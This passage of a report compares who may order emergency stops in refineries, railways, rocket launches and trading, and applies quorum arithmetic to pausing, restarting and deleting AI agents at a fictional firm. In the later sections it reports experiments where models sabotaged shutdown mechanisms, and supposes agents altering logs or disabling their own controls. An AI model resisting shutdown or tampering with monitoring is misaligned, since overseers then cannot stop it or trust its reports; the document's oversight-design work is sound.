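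ICANN is a less useful model for hiding the approvers from criminals. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists everyone who has held each position, some for fourteen years or more. Publishing the names lets the public judge whether the officers are independent, but it also lets extortionists identify them. IANA can accept that risk more easily than Fennick could, because its officers work for different organisations and a thief would still have to get them into a guarded building.

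The ceremonies are slow, so they suit restarts better than stops. Under IANA's policy, the organisation should be able to hold one at 30 days' notice, and Marta could not have waited for three strangers to fly to Virginia.

### Breaking the glass

Emergency access, often called "break-glass" access after the fire alarms behind a pane, lets one person exceed their normal permissions at once and account for it later. Hospitals use it so that a doctor can open the records of an unconscious patient whom she isn't registered to treat. If Fennick had kept its original rules but added break-glass access, Marta's night might have gone like this:

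1. Marta asks for emergency access to pause the invoice agent and types a one-line reason.
2. The system checks that it is really Marta and grants the access immediately, for one agent and one hour.
3. It alerts Priya, Joel and the security team while Marta is working.
4. It records everything she does in a log that she cannot edit.
5. The access expires by itself, and the agent stays paused until someone with restart authority decides otherwise.
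6. On Monday, a reviewer from outside Marta's team compares the log with her reason and decides whether the pause was justified.

The second person still checks the action, but only afterwards, which suits a short pause but not a restart. The emergency access should also be narrow. If Marta's emergency login could disable the monitors as well as pause the agent, anyone who stole it would have a reason to use it.

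Somebody also has to read the logs. If staff use emergency access every day because their ordinary permissions are too tight, the reviewer will soon approve all cases without looking, including any malicious ones. Frequent use is a sign that the company should change the ordinary permissions.

### Doing the same job twice

In ISE-T, two administrators each make the same change, and the system compares their results before the change takes effect. The administrators may use different methods, as long as the results are equivalent. If the results differ, the system does not change the real machine until the administrators resolve the difference. ISE-T's designers built a prototype for Linux.

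Working this way takes twice the labour and would be absurd for an emergency pause, but it suits maintenance on the controls much better. If a colleague had repeated the Friday engineer's work at Fennick on a second copy and remembered to switch the automatic cut-out back on, the two copies would have differed and the system would have held back the change. But if both had followed a checklist that omitted that step, the copies would have matched and the cut-out would have stayed off all weekend.

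## Who may stop the work in industries that depend on emergency stops?

Fennick can use access-control research to check whether it has split its permissions safely, but not to decide which employee should be able to order a stop. Refineries, railways, rocket ranges and trading firms have all had to make that decision, often after an accident. They differ on who may recommend a stop, who may order it, who carries it out, and how independent those people are of anyone who gains if work continues.

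### Refineries

Switching off a refinery abruptly can cause the accident that the shutdown was meant to prevent. The vessels hold hot, pressurized, flammable material, some of it still reacting, and the running equipment keeps it under control. If a cooling pump stops while a reaction is giving off heat, the rising temperature speeds up the reaction, which gives off more heat, and the vessel may burst. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, which Perez calls a sequenced shutdown. Even when a US federal court halts work because of an imminent danger, it may not bar the people needed to stop the plant "in a safe and orderly manner".

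Software agents can pose a milder version of this problem, because someone has to find and cancel the tasks and instructions that a halted agent leaves behind.

US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators" because the order of steps matters. The Environmental Protection Agency's version, which CustomsMobile's *Operating procedures* reproduces, also requires plants to write down the conditions that call for an emergency shutdown. Under *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall*, a 1980 Supreme Court decision, other employees may refuse a task that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, but their refusal doesn't shut down the plant.

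California gave workers more say after a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. *California's Revised Safety Regulations for Oil Refineries* (Wilson, 2020) reports that a corroded pipe failed there in August 2012, endangering 19 workers, and that some 15,000 residents sought medical attention. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, says Chevron's own experts had recommended in five reports that the company act against this kind of corrosion. Managers had not followed the recommendations, and the pipe broke where the experts had predicted. The US Chemical Safety Board also found that staff had noticed a leak earlier that afternoon and that the unit kept running while they looked for the source.

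Under the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, which took effect in October 2017, any employee, including a contractor's, may recommend that the operator in charge of a unit partly or completely shut it down. The operator may then do so without asking a manager. The refinery must document both the recommendations and the shutdowns, so an investigator can later see which recommendations did not lead to a shutdown.

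At Fennick, this arrangement would have saved half an hour. Marta would have phoned Joel with her recommendation, Joel would have decided, and the duty director could have read about it in the morning.

The operator isn't independent, since he works for the company that loses money while the unit is down. The rule indirectly addresses the resulting pressure to keep the unit running. At least every five years, a refinery must assess its safety culture, including whether its bonus schemes discourage staff from reporting hazards. Before it cuts staffing or changes shift lengths in operations or emergency response for more than 90 days, it must assess the effects in writing and tell the affected employees. An AI company could adopt the same requirement for any plan to cut its night-shift staff.

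A qualified operator can also misread the danger. In 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, and the staff blamed a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. The right to recommend a shutdown helps most when someone has seen something the control room has not.

The effect of California's stop-work clause is hard to judge. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) reports significant improvements since refineries began complying, but this is the regulator's own assessment, and it covers the entire rule rather than the clause alone. After an industry trade association sued, the state proposed changes, which the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Notice of Public Hearing* scheduled for discussion in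 January 2026. One addition would make explicit that an employer need not accept employee representatives' recommendations.

### Railways

A stopped train is an obstacle to the train behind it, so railways had to decide who could warn other drivers. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted in a London archive, gave this authority to almost anyone likely to be near an obstruction. Engine drivers, guards, gatekeepers and the men who signalled in fog all carried detonators, small explosive charges that they clipped to the rail to go off under a passing wheel. If a train stopped on the line, the guard at the rear had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, or to a signal box if he reached one sooner, and leave detonators along the way.

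A driver who ran over a detonator had to stop and then proceed cautiously. He was not allowed to dismiss the warning as a mistake. If no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal, so he also had to stop when communication broke down. Under a similar rule at Fennick, Joel would have paused the agent the first time the director failed to answer her phone.

As trains became faster, guards could no longer walk back far enough in time, so they came to rely on radio, telephone, and a wire that a crew member clips across both rails. The wire makes the signalling system treat the line as occupied and turn the signals behind the train to danger.

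Railways also had to decide what passengers could do. An 1868 law required trains to give passengers a way to communicate with the crew. By 1933 the Metropolitan had an alarm handle that was meant to stop the train, with a £5 penalty for improper use. On current trains, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform. The passenger can then report smoke in the carriage, and the driver can use knowledge of the line to avoid stopping in a tunnel.

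This also limits the damage from pranks. Perez cites the British operator Greater Anglia, which counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018 that caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Such counts of wrongful stops are rare.

An evacuation on the London Underground shows what can go wrong after an alarm has worked. On 25 August 2013, smoke and a smell of burning entered a train as it left Holland Park station. A passenger pulled the alarm, and the train stopped with its front in the tunnel. According to BBC News' *'Potential for injuries' in Tube evacuation*, the driver did not know about the smoke. Passengers waited four minutes before the driver opened the doors that were still beside the platform, according to the official summary reprinted in *Monday Accident & Lessons Learned* (Paradies, 2014). By then about 13 passengers, including children, had climbed out through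 the doors at the ends of the carriages.

The smoke came from an overheated motor. Thornley (2014), in *Investigators Recommend Changes After Holland Park Evacuation*, explains that there was virtually no risk of fire, but the passengers could have been hurt falling from the train. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) found that fear spread because passengers "perceived little or no response". The passengers had stopped the train, but they did not know whether anyone had understood why.

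London Underground only partly learned the lesson. RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* records that the company reviewed the design of the alarm and proposed no further action. RAIB's chief inspector told Railway Gazette that the company used the incident in staff training for some years and then dropped it. In May 2023, at Clapham Common station, about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers let themselves out of another smoky train that had stopped partly in a tunnel. RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) lists London Underground's failure to retain the lessons from Holland Park as a possible underlying factor.

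An analyst at an AI company who raises an alarm and hears nothing may also try something cruder, such as asking the data centre to cut the power. The company can make that less likely by immediately acknowledging every alarm and telling the analyst who is deciding and by when.

In July 2013, a few weeks before the Holland Park evacuation, shutting down a locomotive's engine contributed to a much worse railway accident. An engineer had parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on its air brakes. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running to supply the air brakes, their pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town, derailed and exploded, killing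 47 people.

The firefighters had good reason to stop the engine, but the engine was also keeping the train in place. An engineer who shuts down a server to stop an AI agent could make a similar mistake if the program that monitors other agents runs on the same machine. Whoever carries out a stop needs to know, or be able to ask, what else depends on the thing they are switching off.

### Rocket launches

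When an off-course rocket threatens a town, someone may have to destroy it within seconds, along with a satellite that took years to build. The US Space Force therefore gives that decision to someone other than the launch customer. On its ranges, a Mission Flight Control Officer decides whether to end the flight if ground staff control the rocket's destruct system. This officer answers to the range commander, according to an instruction from Space Systems Command (2022), which runs the ranges. The officer can also hold the countdown if the range's tracking or other instruments fail.

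The officer doesn't have to invent a standard in the heat of the moment. The range's safety office writes the mission rules before the launch, and for government launches the commander or a delegate approves them. The rules should cover at least these situations:

- Tracking data confirm that the rocket has broken a safety limit. In particular, the point where it would land if its engines cut out may have crossed a boundary called the destruct line.
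- The rocket hasn't crossed a line, but it is flying so erratically that the officer judges it too dangerous to continue.
- Nobody knows how the rocket is performing, and it could still break a limit.

In the last situation, missing information counts towards stopping, as it did for the Metropolitan's drivers.

The officer also has independent evidence, information that neither the system nor the team that profits from it could have altered. Besides the data the rocket transmits, the range uses its own tracking equipment, ground observers and cameras near the launch pad. On the officer's screen, an arrow laid over the camera picture shows the planned direction of flight, so the officer can see a rocket leaning the wrong way even if its instruments show no problem.

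Officers train on simulators, and their exercises include destroying a rocket. This practice is especially important because few of them will ever have to do it during a real launch. In an equivalent exercise at an AI company, the night shift would shut down a copy of a valuable customer's system while an actor played the customer on the phone.

The range is also more careful than Fennick about confirming that a stop has worked. At Fennick, Joel went to bed as soon as his screen turned grey. At the range, if a launch is aborted and the rocket's condition is unknown, staff assume it could lift off without warning. They keep the destruct system ready until a safety team has verified that the rocket is no longer set up to launch. After a failed ignition, they generally treat the rocket as live for 30 minutes.

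The flight control officer's independence has limits. Space Systems Command also buys launches for the Space Force, so the officer's own organisation is sometimes the customer. Its *Guidance Memorandum to AFSPCI 13-610, Launch & Range Operations* (June 2026) gives the range commander or a designee the decision to launch government missions, so the officer answers to someone who may have just approved the flight. The memorandum also deletes a standard table of launch-day positions and leaves each commander to identify the mandatory ones.

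Commercial launches need a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration, and all such licensing now falls under a single set of rules, Part 450 (FAA, 2026). The rules, set out in eCFR's *Safety criteria*, require the launch company to appoint a mission director, who gives final approval to proceed, and a safety official, who monitors compliance independently and has direct access to the director. The director must ensure that all the official's concerns are addressed. But the company chooses both people, and the rules do not reserve the power to end a flight for the safety official.

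The company must define in advance, by name or job title, who may issue commands to hold, resume or abort. Those people need direct access to live safety data. Everyone in a safety-critical job must have current training, and the company must set minimum rest periods, including one before the countdown shift. Fennick met few of these modest requirements. Marta had the live data but no authority, and the director who had the authority was woken up to use it.

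The licence rules rely more on limits set before launch than on an independent person. The flight safety system must end the flight if valid data show that the rocket has broken a limit, or if the tracking data are invalid and the rocket could break one. The company must also design the limits so that an abort does not expose the public to more risk than letting the rocket fly on, because destroying it creates falling debris. Many rockets now carry autonomous systems that apply the limits without a human command, so people make the important choices when they set the limits.

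### Automated trading

Knight Capital, a large US stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million after its software malfunctioned for about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, described the failure in a 2013 order against the firm. A technician had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market, and nobody else checked the work. The eighth server still had old code that no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept buying and selling. Knight's system made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

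Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the order-routing software. Knight had not designed those messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Once trading began, Knight relied on its technology team to diagnose the fault while the system continued to trade. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which caused those servers to malfunction as well. Knight had no written supervisory procedure for such an incident, and its engineers had no rule about when to stop looking for the cause and cut the system off from the market.

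Since January 2018, the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to maintain a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders. A firm's compliance staff, who check that it obeys the rules, must either have access to that function themselves or be in direct contact at all times with someone who does. They must also understand at least in general how the algorithms work, so that they can recognise a problem even if the trader denies there is one.

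The trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk-control function must both monitor it during trading hours. The risk-control function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. Alerts must reach both within five seconds of the event. This is a good way to bring independent judgement close to the controls. But the regulation does not name the person who must give the order to stop, and a compliance officer who has to phone a colleague to use the switch still depends on that colleague being willing to do so.

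The kill function cancels orders that are waiting at an exchange. It can't reverse completed trades, and Knight's software was completing trades almost as fast as it sent orders. A firm in that position would also have to stop the software from sending new orders. Cancelling every order can leave a firm exposed if it has bought one asset and is still waiting to sell another to balance it. A trading firm, like a refinery, needs to know what state a sudden stop will leave it in.

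### What carries over to AI

The table compares the people involved in each arrangement. Rocket launches have two rows because the federal ranges and the licence rules give different people the power to stop.

| Industry | Who may recommend | Who may order | Who carries it out | Independence from those who gain by continuing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California refineries | Any employee or contractor | The operator in charge of the unit | Qualified operators | Low, since the operator works for the refinery |
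| Railways | Passengers, through the alarm | Under the 1898 rules, many grades of staff near an obstruction | The driver | Passengers are independent; staff are not |
| Rockets with ground-commanded destruct systems on federal ranges | Safety staff and observers | The Mission Flight Control Officer | The officer, through the destruct system | High when the customer is a private company, lower when it is the Space Force |
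| Other licensed commercial launches | The company's safety official | The people the company names in advance | The flight safety system | Low, but the company must set limits before the flight |
| EU algorithmic trading | Compliance and risk-control staff | Whoever the firm chooses | Staff with access to the kill function | Risk control does not report to the trader |

In the refinery, on the old railway and at the federal range, the person who may order a stop is close to the work and does not have to wait for a senior manager. None of the rules described here requires a second signature for an emergency stop. The number of people who may order one depends partly on how much harm an abrupt stop can do. A gatekeeper could stop a train because an unnecessary halt usually caused only a delay, but a refinery reserves the order for someone who knows how to shut the unit down safely.

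More people may recommend a stop than may order one, and those who recommend it are often more independent of the operation. A passenger or a compliance officer has less to lose from an interruption than the person running the process. An AI company could let any employee, contractor or customer recommend a stop while giving the decision to a trained person on shift.

That is harder for AI because several firms may each control part of an agent, whereas a refinery operator controls the whole unit. A victim may not know which firm to ask for a stop, as Hugging Face found in July. Trading offers a partial precedent, because the EU also requires exchanges to have their own kill functions. A trading firm can ask an exchange to use one when a technical fault prevents the firm from cancelling its own orders. The firm that deploys an agent could make a similar agreement with its model provider and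 cloud company in advance, including a way to prove that a request is genuine.

There is also less agreement about what counts as danger with AI agents. A rocket range can draw a destruct line on a map, and a refinery can write down the highest safe pressure in a vessel. Perez finds that regulated AI firms largely judge for themselves when the evidence justifies a stop. An agent opening eleven file-sharing accounts might be an emergency at Fennick but routine at a marketing agency.

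Some agents go wrong through a series of small steps, each of which looks reasonable. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), cited by Perez, tested a monitor that looked for such patterns. It detected 94.7 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That is encouraging, but one experiment can't establish a standard that a night-shift engineer could rely on the way a range officer relies on the destruct line.

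Unlike a train, an AI system may also interfere with the decision to stop it. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, that attackers had built to reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. The investigators found it only because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown. People planned that attack, but an AI agent might disable its own controls while pursuing a task.

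In experiments that Perez reviews, Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish their work. The scenarios were artificial, and models often suspect that they are being tested, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often sabotage happens in ordinary use. On a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks, models resisted shutdown in about 16 per cent of cases.

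Even the lower figure is a reason not to rely on an agent's own reports when deciding whether to stop it or checking whether it has stopped. The people in charge need separate evidence, like the footage from the range's cameras. At Fennick, this could have been the network traffic records in which Marta spotted the restarted agent by chance, as long as the agent had no permission to edit them.

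## How many people should it take to stop a system, and how many to restart it?

A refinery operator or a range officer can order an emergency stop alone, while a nuclear launch takes several people. This makes sense because a mistaken launch would do far more harm than an unnecessary stop. An AI company can likewise decide how many people it should take to pause, restart or delete a system by considering how much harm each action would do if it were a mistake.

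### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the military version of this problem the "always/never" dilemma. War on the Rocks explains that nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch without a legal order. Feaver and Geers add a third demand in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, that civilian leaders control these weapons much more tightly than ordinary ones. Meeting one demand often makes another harder to meet. For example, a coded lock on a warhead that stops a rogue officer also stops a loyal one who has lost contact with the president during an attack.

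American presidents protected the "always" side partly through pre-delegation, authorising commanders in advance to act in specified circumstances. Instructions from 1957 let the armed forces use nuclear weapons if there was no time for a presidential decision. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders held such authority. The arrangement was inexpensive and would have survived the destruction of Washington.

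Pre-delegation weakened the "never" side. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander who can launch without the president can also make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below him. He may also interpret his instructions broadly. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the US bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues that delegating nuclear use to lower-level commanders early in a crisis endangers stability.

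For AI shutdown, "always" means that staff stop every system they should, and "never" means that nobody stops one without good reason. Delegation is much safer here than in nuclear command. Feaver and Geers find the case for delegation stronger with defensive weapons, such as air-defence missiles, because commanders have little time to use them and an unauthorised use may do less harm. Both reasons applied even more strongly to Marta at Fennick, who had minutes to act when a mistaken pause would have delayed some invoices. Fennick's directors could have kept control by writing down in advance when the night shift may pause an agent, and by taking over the decision once someone reached them.

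### What a quorum does to the two errors

Suppose Fennick gives three people the power to stop its invoice agent, and each judges every alarm separately. Suppose also that each person fails to act in a real emergency with probability m = 0.1, because they are asleep, out of reach or unconvinced, and wrongly acts on a false alarm with probability w = 0.01.

If a stop takes k people out of n, the company misses a real emergency when fewer than k of them act:

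missed = Σ C(n, i) (1 − m)ⁱ mⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k − 1.

It stops the system wrongly when at least k people act on a false alarm:

wrongful = Σ C(n, i) wⁱ (1 − w)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n.

Here i is the number of people who act, C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n, and Σ means the sum of the results. With a quorum of two out of three, for example, Fennick misses an emergency if nobody acts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001) or if exactly one person does (3 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.027), for a total probability of 0.028.

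The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 10,000 alarms, assuming that 100 (1 per cent) are real emergencies and 9,900 are false alarms.

| People needed | Chance of missing a real emergency | Chance of stopping on a false alarm | Missed stops | Wrongful stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of one | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 99 |
| One of three | 0.001 | 0.0297 | 0.1 | 294 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.0003 | 2.8 | 3 |
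| Three of three | 0.271 | 0.000001 | 27 | 0.01 |
| Two of five | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 10 |

Requiring all three people to agree almost eliminates wrongful stops, but the company then misses more than a quarter of real emergencies, which is more than it would miss if one person decided alone.

Whether stopping the system should take one or two of the three people depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Requiring two prevents about 291 wrongful stops but adds 2.7 missed ones, a ratio of about 108 to 1. Letting any one of the three act is therefore better if a missed stop is more than about 108 times as harmful as a wrongful one.

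Pausing an invoice agent for an hour easily passes that test if the alternative is a break-in at a hospital. Cutting off the hospital's whole account might not, because a wrongful stop would also do a lot of harm.

The threshold also depends on what share of alarms are real. It falls to about 10 if one alarm in ten is real, and rises to nearly 1,100 if only one in a thousand is. A company that improves its detection can therefore give individuals more power to stop a system, while one with constant false alarms has a better case for a second opinion.

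A two-of-five rule looks better than a one-of-three rule on both measures. With five people, at least two are likely to respond, and the second person catches most mistakes. But Fennick's whole team in this example is five people, so all of them would have to be on call every night. If each had an even chance of answering in time, the team would miss 19 per cent of emergencies under a two-of-five rule, compared with 3 per cent if any one of the five could act. The larger group may also become less careful, as Sagan warned about guards.

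### One cause that misleads everyone

The formulas assume that people make their mistakes independently. In practice the three holders may all use the same dashboard, phone network or chain of command. Suppose that in 2 per cent of real emergencies a single cause misleads or silences all of them. It could be a broken monitor, or an AI agent that has altered the logs they rely on. The chance of a missed stop becomes

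missed with a shared cause = 0.02 + 0.98 × (the chance of a missed stop without it).

| People needed | Missed, if errors are independent | Missed, with the shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of three | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| One of four | 0.0001 | 0.0201 |
| Two of five | 0.0005 | 0.0205 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.047 |
| Three of three | 0.271 | 0.286 |

When any one of three holders can stop the system, they now miss about 21 times as many emergencies as before, and adding holders cannot bring the miss rate below 0.02. For every 110,000 alarms, a fourth holder would prevent about one missed stop and cause about 1,000 more wrongful stops.

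The shared cause barely affects the choice between requiring one of three holders to stop the system and requiring two, because it adds a similar number of missed stops to both. The threshold moves only from 108 to 110. But because of the shared cause, Fennick would gain more from spending the next hire's salary on a second source of evidence than on a fourth holder.

A shared cause can also produce wrongful stops. If one false alarm in 200 came with a forgery good enough to fool all three people, the two-of-three rule would allow about 52 wrongful stops in 10,000 false alarms instead of 3. Requiring all three to agree would only reduce that to 50.

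### Voting in industrial safety systems

Engineers who design automatic shutdowns for chemical plants and oil platforms face the same choice with sensors. They call it voting, and write "1oo2" when one of two sensors is enough to shut down the plant and "2oo2" when both are needed. According to exida, which certifies safety equipment, designers use 1oo2 to improve safety and 2oo2 to reduce spurious trips (wrongful stops).

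exida gives formulas for the average probability that each arrangement fails when the plant needs it:

1oo2: (λₙT)² / 3 + λ꜀T / 2

2oo2: λₙT + λ꜀T / 2

Here λₙ is the rate of dangerous faults that affect one sensor alone, λ꜀ is the rate of those that affect both at once, and T is the time between tests. The beta factor is the share of faults that have a common cause.

Suppose each sensor develops a dangerous hidden fault once in 50 years, and staff test both every year. If no faults are shared, a 1oo2 pair, in which either sensor can trigger the shutdown, fails about 1.3 times in 10,000 demands. If a tenth of faults affect both sensors at once, it fails about 11 times, and shared faults cause nine-tenths of those failures. A 2oo2 pair, which needs both sensors to trigger the shutdown, fails about 200 times in 10,000 without shared faults and 190 times with them. The rate falls slightly because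 a fault in either sensor blocks the shutdown, so two faults that occur together block it less often than two that occur separately.

Another remedy, which the quorum arithmetic leaves out, is to test more often. According to the formulas, testing the 1oo2 pair every six months instead of every year halves its failure rate, even though the beta factor stays the same. Drills could serve the same purpose for people. If each holder actually paused a test system every month, they would find an expired password or a wrong phone number before an emergency.

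Shared faults are common enough in industry for engineers to measure them. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) derived beta factors, the fraction of failures that share a cause, from some 12,000 maintenance notifications at six petroleum facilities. Their values were higher than those in many earlier data sources.

Using different kinds of sensor should help, though perhaps not dramatically. In *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis*, Nero (2025) used mathematical case studies, not field measurements, to calculate that allowing for differences between channels lowers the effective beta factor by 4 to 28 per cent. If the largest reduction applied to Fennick's invented 2 per cent, the floor would fall to about 1.4 per cent.

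Industrial engineers also take wrongful stops seriously. The PDS method, described in a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2009), estimates lost production as well as the chance that a safety system is unavailable, and it includes human failures. A wrongful stop can itself be dangerous, since staff may make mistakes while resetting and restarting the plant. An AI company should likewise count the pauses that turned out to be needless, so that it can replace the 0.1 and 0.01 in Fennick's table with real figures.

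### One person may pause, several must agree to restart

Many of these considerations support a rule that any one of a few trained people may pause a system, but several must agree to restart it. Machinery standards already follow the first half of this rule. Perez cites ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, which requires a stop function that "a single human action" can trigger and that overrides the machine's other functions.

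The same arithmetic applies to restarts. Suppose three approvers each have an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system. If any one of them can authorise a restart, an impatient manager can ask each in turn, and the unsafe system gets through 27 per cent of the time. If two must agree, the figure is 2.8 per cent, and if all three must, it is 0.1 per cent. Restarts can usually wait until more approvers are available, so requiring a higher quorum does less harm here than in an emergency.

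Requiring a quorum to restart costs money, because a slow restart prolongs every needless pause. If a needless one-hour pause costs the hospital $1,000, letting any one of the three holders pause the system alone is worthwhile when a missed stop would cost more than about $108,000. If assembling the restart quorum takes a day and the losses grow in proportion, the same mistake costs $24,000, and the threshold rises to about $2.6 million. A company that wants to let individuals pause systems quickly therefore needs restart approvers who can review a simple case within an hour or two.

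The number of people who can pause the system also matters. If Fennick grew and gave 50 employees that power, each with the same 1 per cent error rate, about two in five false alarms would end in a pause. Fennick could instead give the power to fewer people and let other employees recommend a pause to them, as refinery workers in California do.

The rule's main weakness is that one person can pause the system repeatedly, which turns a power meant to be minor into a veto. If a restart takes six hours to approve, an employee who pauses the system four times a day keeps it off permanently, even if the approvers agree to every restart.

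An agency can renew a stop even after a court has ruled against it. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The judge found the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding because the injunction covered only the first order.

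People still disagree about whether the suspension was justified, but it was costly. Perez cites an estimate that deepwater permits fell by about 71 per cent and that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs. Rigs left the area, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A pause that is technically easy to reverse may still do lasting damage if customers or suppliers have gone elsewhere by the time it ends.

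Fennick could limit repeated pauses by requiring a second person to approve another pause based on the same evidence. It should not cap the number of pauses, because a system that has just restarted may well misbehave again, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they began reaching the internet a day after evaluations resumed. When there is new evidence, each person should again be able to pause the system alone. Someone outside the team should decide whether the evidence is new, but only after the pause has begun.

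### Steps that nobody can undo

Deleting a model's weights, sometimes described as the ultimate shutdown, should follow a different rule from pausing the model. If the deletion was a mistake, the company may have lost a model that took months to train and destroyed evidence that investigators need to find out what went wrong. Deletion also doesn't help against copies that someone has already taken.

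Waiting usually does little harm once the model has stopped running, which reverses the balance between the two errors and makes a higher quorum reasonable. With the error rates in Fennick's example, suppose half of all requests to delete a model are justified. Requiring all three people is then better than requiring two if a wrongful deletion does more than about 800 times as much harm as a failure to delete. If only one request in a hundred is justified, the threshold falls to about eight times. The approvers also have days to respond instead of minutes, so they should miss fewer justified requests than the table implies.

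Perez proposes that the law could require a delay before specified actions become final, so that an authorised person can still intervene. A deleted file, for example, could remain recoverable for a period. His proposal is about actions by AI agents, but the same delay would protect a company from its own staff. One engineer could then move a model to locked storage immediately, and a larger group could decide later whether to destroy it. The locked copy would need the same protection as any other model weights.

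Delay is sometimes unacceptable. Regulators have ordered companies to delete models built unlawfully, as the US Federal Trade Commission did with Everalbum in 2021. A company can't let its own approvers block such an order, but it could still require several people to confirm that it has identified the right files.

### The stopped train at Lac-Mégantic

If a restart needs several approvals, the system may stay stopped for a long time, so it has to be safe while stopped. The train that rolled into Lac-Mégantic in 2013 had been parked for about two hours, and its air brakes had slowly lost pressure after firefighters shut down the engine.

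The hand brakes should have held the train without the air brakes. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the engineer had applied seven hand brakes. Company rules required at least nine, and the train needed between 17 and 26. He tested whether the hand brakes would hold but left the locomotive's air brakes on, so the train didn't move and he reported it secure.

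More people then had a chance to notice the problem. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* recounts that a taxi driver who came to collect the engineer saw smoke and was uneasy about leaving the locomotive running because oil was landing on his windscreen. After the fire, the railway could not reach an employee with experience of driving and repairing locomotives, so it sent a track foreman. The foreman and the firefighters left after discussing the train with the traffic controller, a qualified engineer who had secured trains at the same spot.

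Requiring three people to agree before leaving a stopped train would probably not have prevented the disaster. The faulty test was a common cause of error because it would have given all three the same false reason to think that the hand brakes were sufficient. The investigators also could not conclude that a second crew member would have made a difference, although Canada later banned single-person crews on trains carrying dangerous goods.

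The train also had an automatic safeguard that should have applied the brakes on every car when air pressure dropped, but the air leaked at only about one pound per square inch per minute, too slowly to trigger it. Even after the derailment, the front section of the locomotives rolled back towards the town centre and hit the rear section. Railway officials tightened the hand brakes at about 3:30 in the morning.

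Perez notes that regulators responded by changing how railways must secure a stopped train, not who may stop one. Transport Canada ordered railways to keep intruders out of the cabs of unattended locomotives and to remove the lever that sets a locomotive's direction. It also barred railways from leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track if it is coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

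An AI company can make the engineer's mistake by testing a halted agent while a temporary safeguard is still in place. If Joel blocks the agent's network access, shuts down its server and sees no traffic for ten minutes, he has mostly tested the block. Someone has to check again after the block has expired and Joel has gone home, to see whether the agent stays off.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

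Aviation has a well-documented example of a quick stop and a demanding restart. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, European regulators a day later, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the day after that. Each acted without waiting for the others or for a finding on the cause. In effect, any one regulator could stop the aircraft in its own airspace.

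The American grounding lasted 20 months. Throughout, the FAA (2021) said it was following "a thorough process, not a prescribed timeline". A fixed date would have encouraged everyone to fit the checks into the time available. The test for ending the grounding was whether Boeing had removed the known danger. Perez observes that the return did not depend on finishing the accident investigations, and the Ethiopian one was still open when the grounding ended.

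The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the steps taken to return the aircraft to service. The agency and outside investigators identified seven safety issues. Boeing proposed new software that used two flight control computers at the same time. The FAA tested how the software behaved when parts failed, audited how Boeing had written it, and flew the aircraft. Pilots from four airlines took part in workload tests. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped evaluate the training, and the public could comment on the design changes and training requirements.

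A Technical Advisory Board reviewed Boeing's proposals separately. Its members came from NASA, the US Air Force, a transport research centre and the FAA, and none had taken part in the original certification. The FAA says it addressed all the board's recommendations for returning the aircraft to service before it lifted the grounding.

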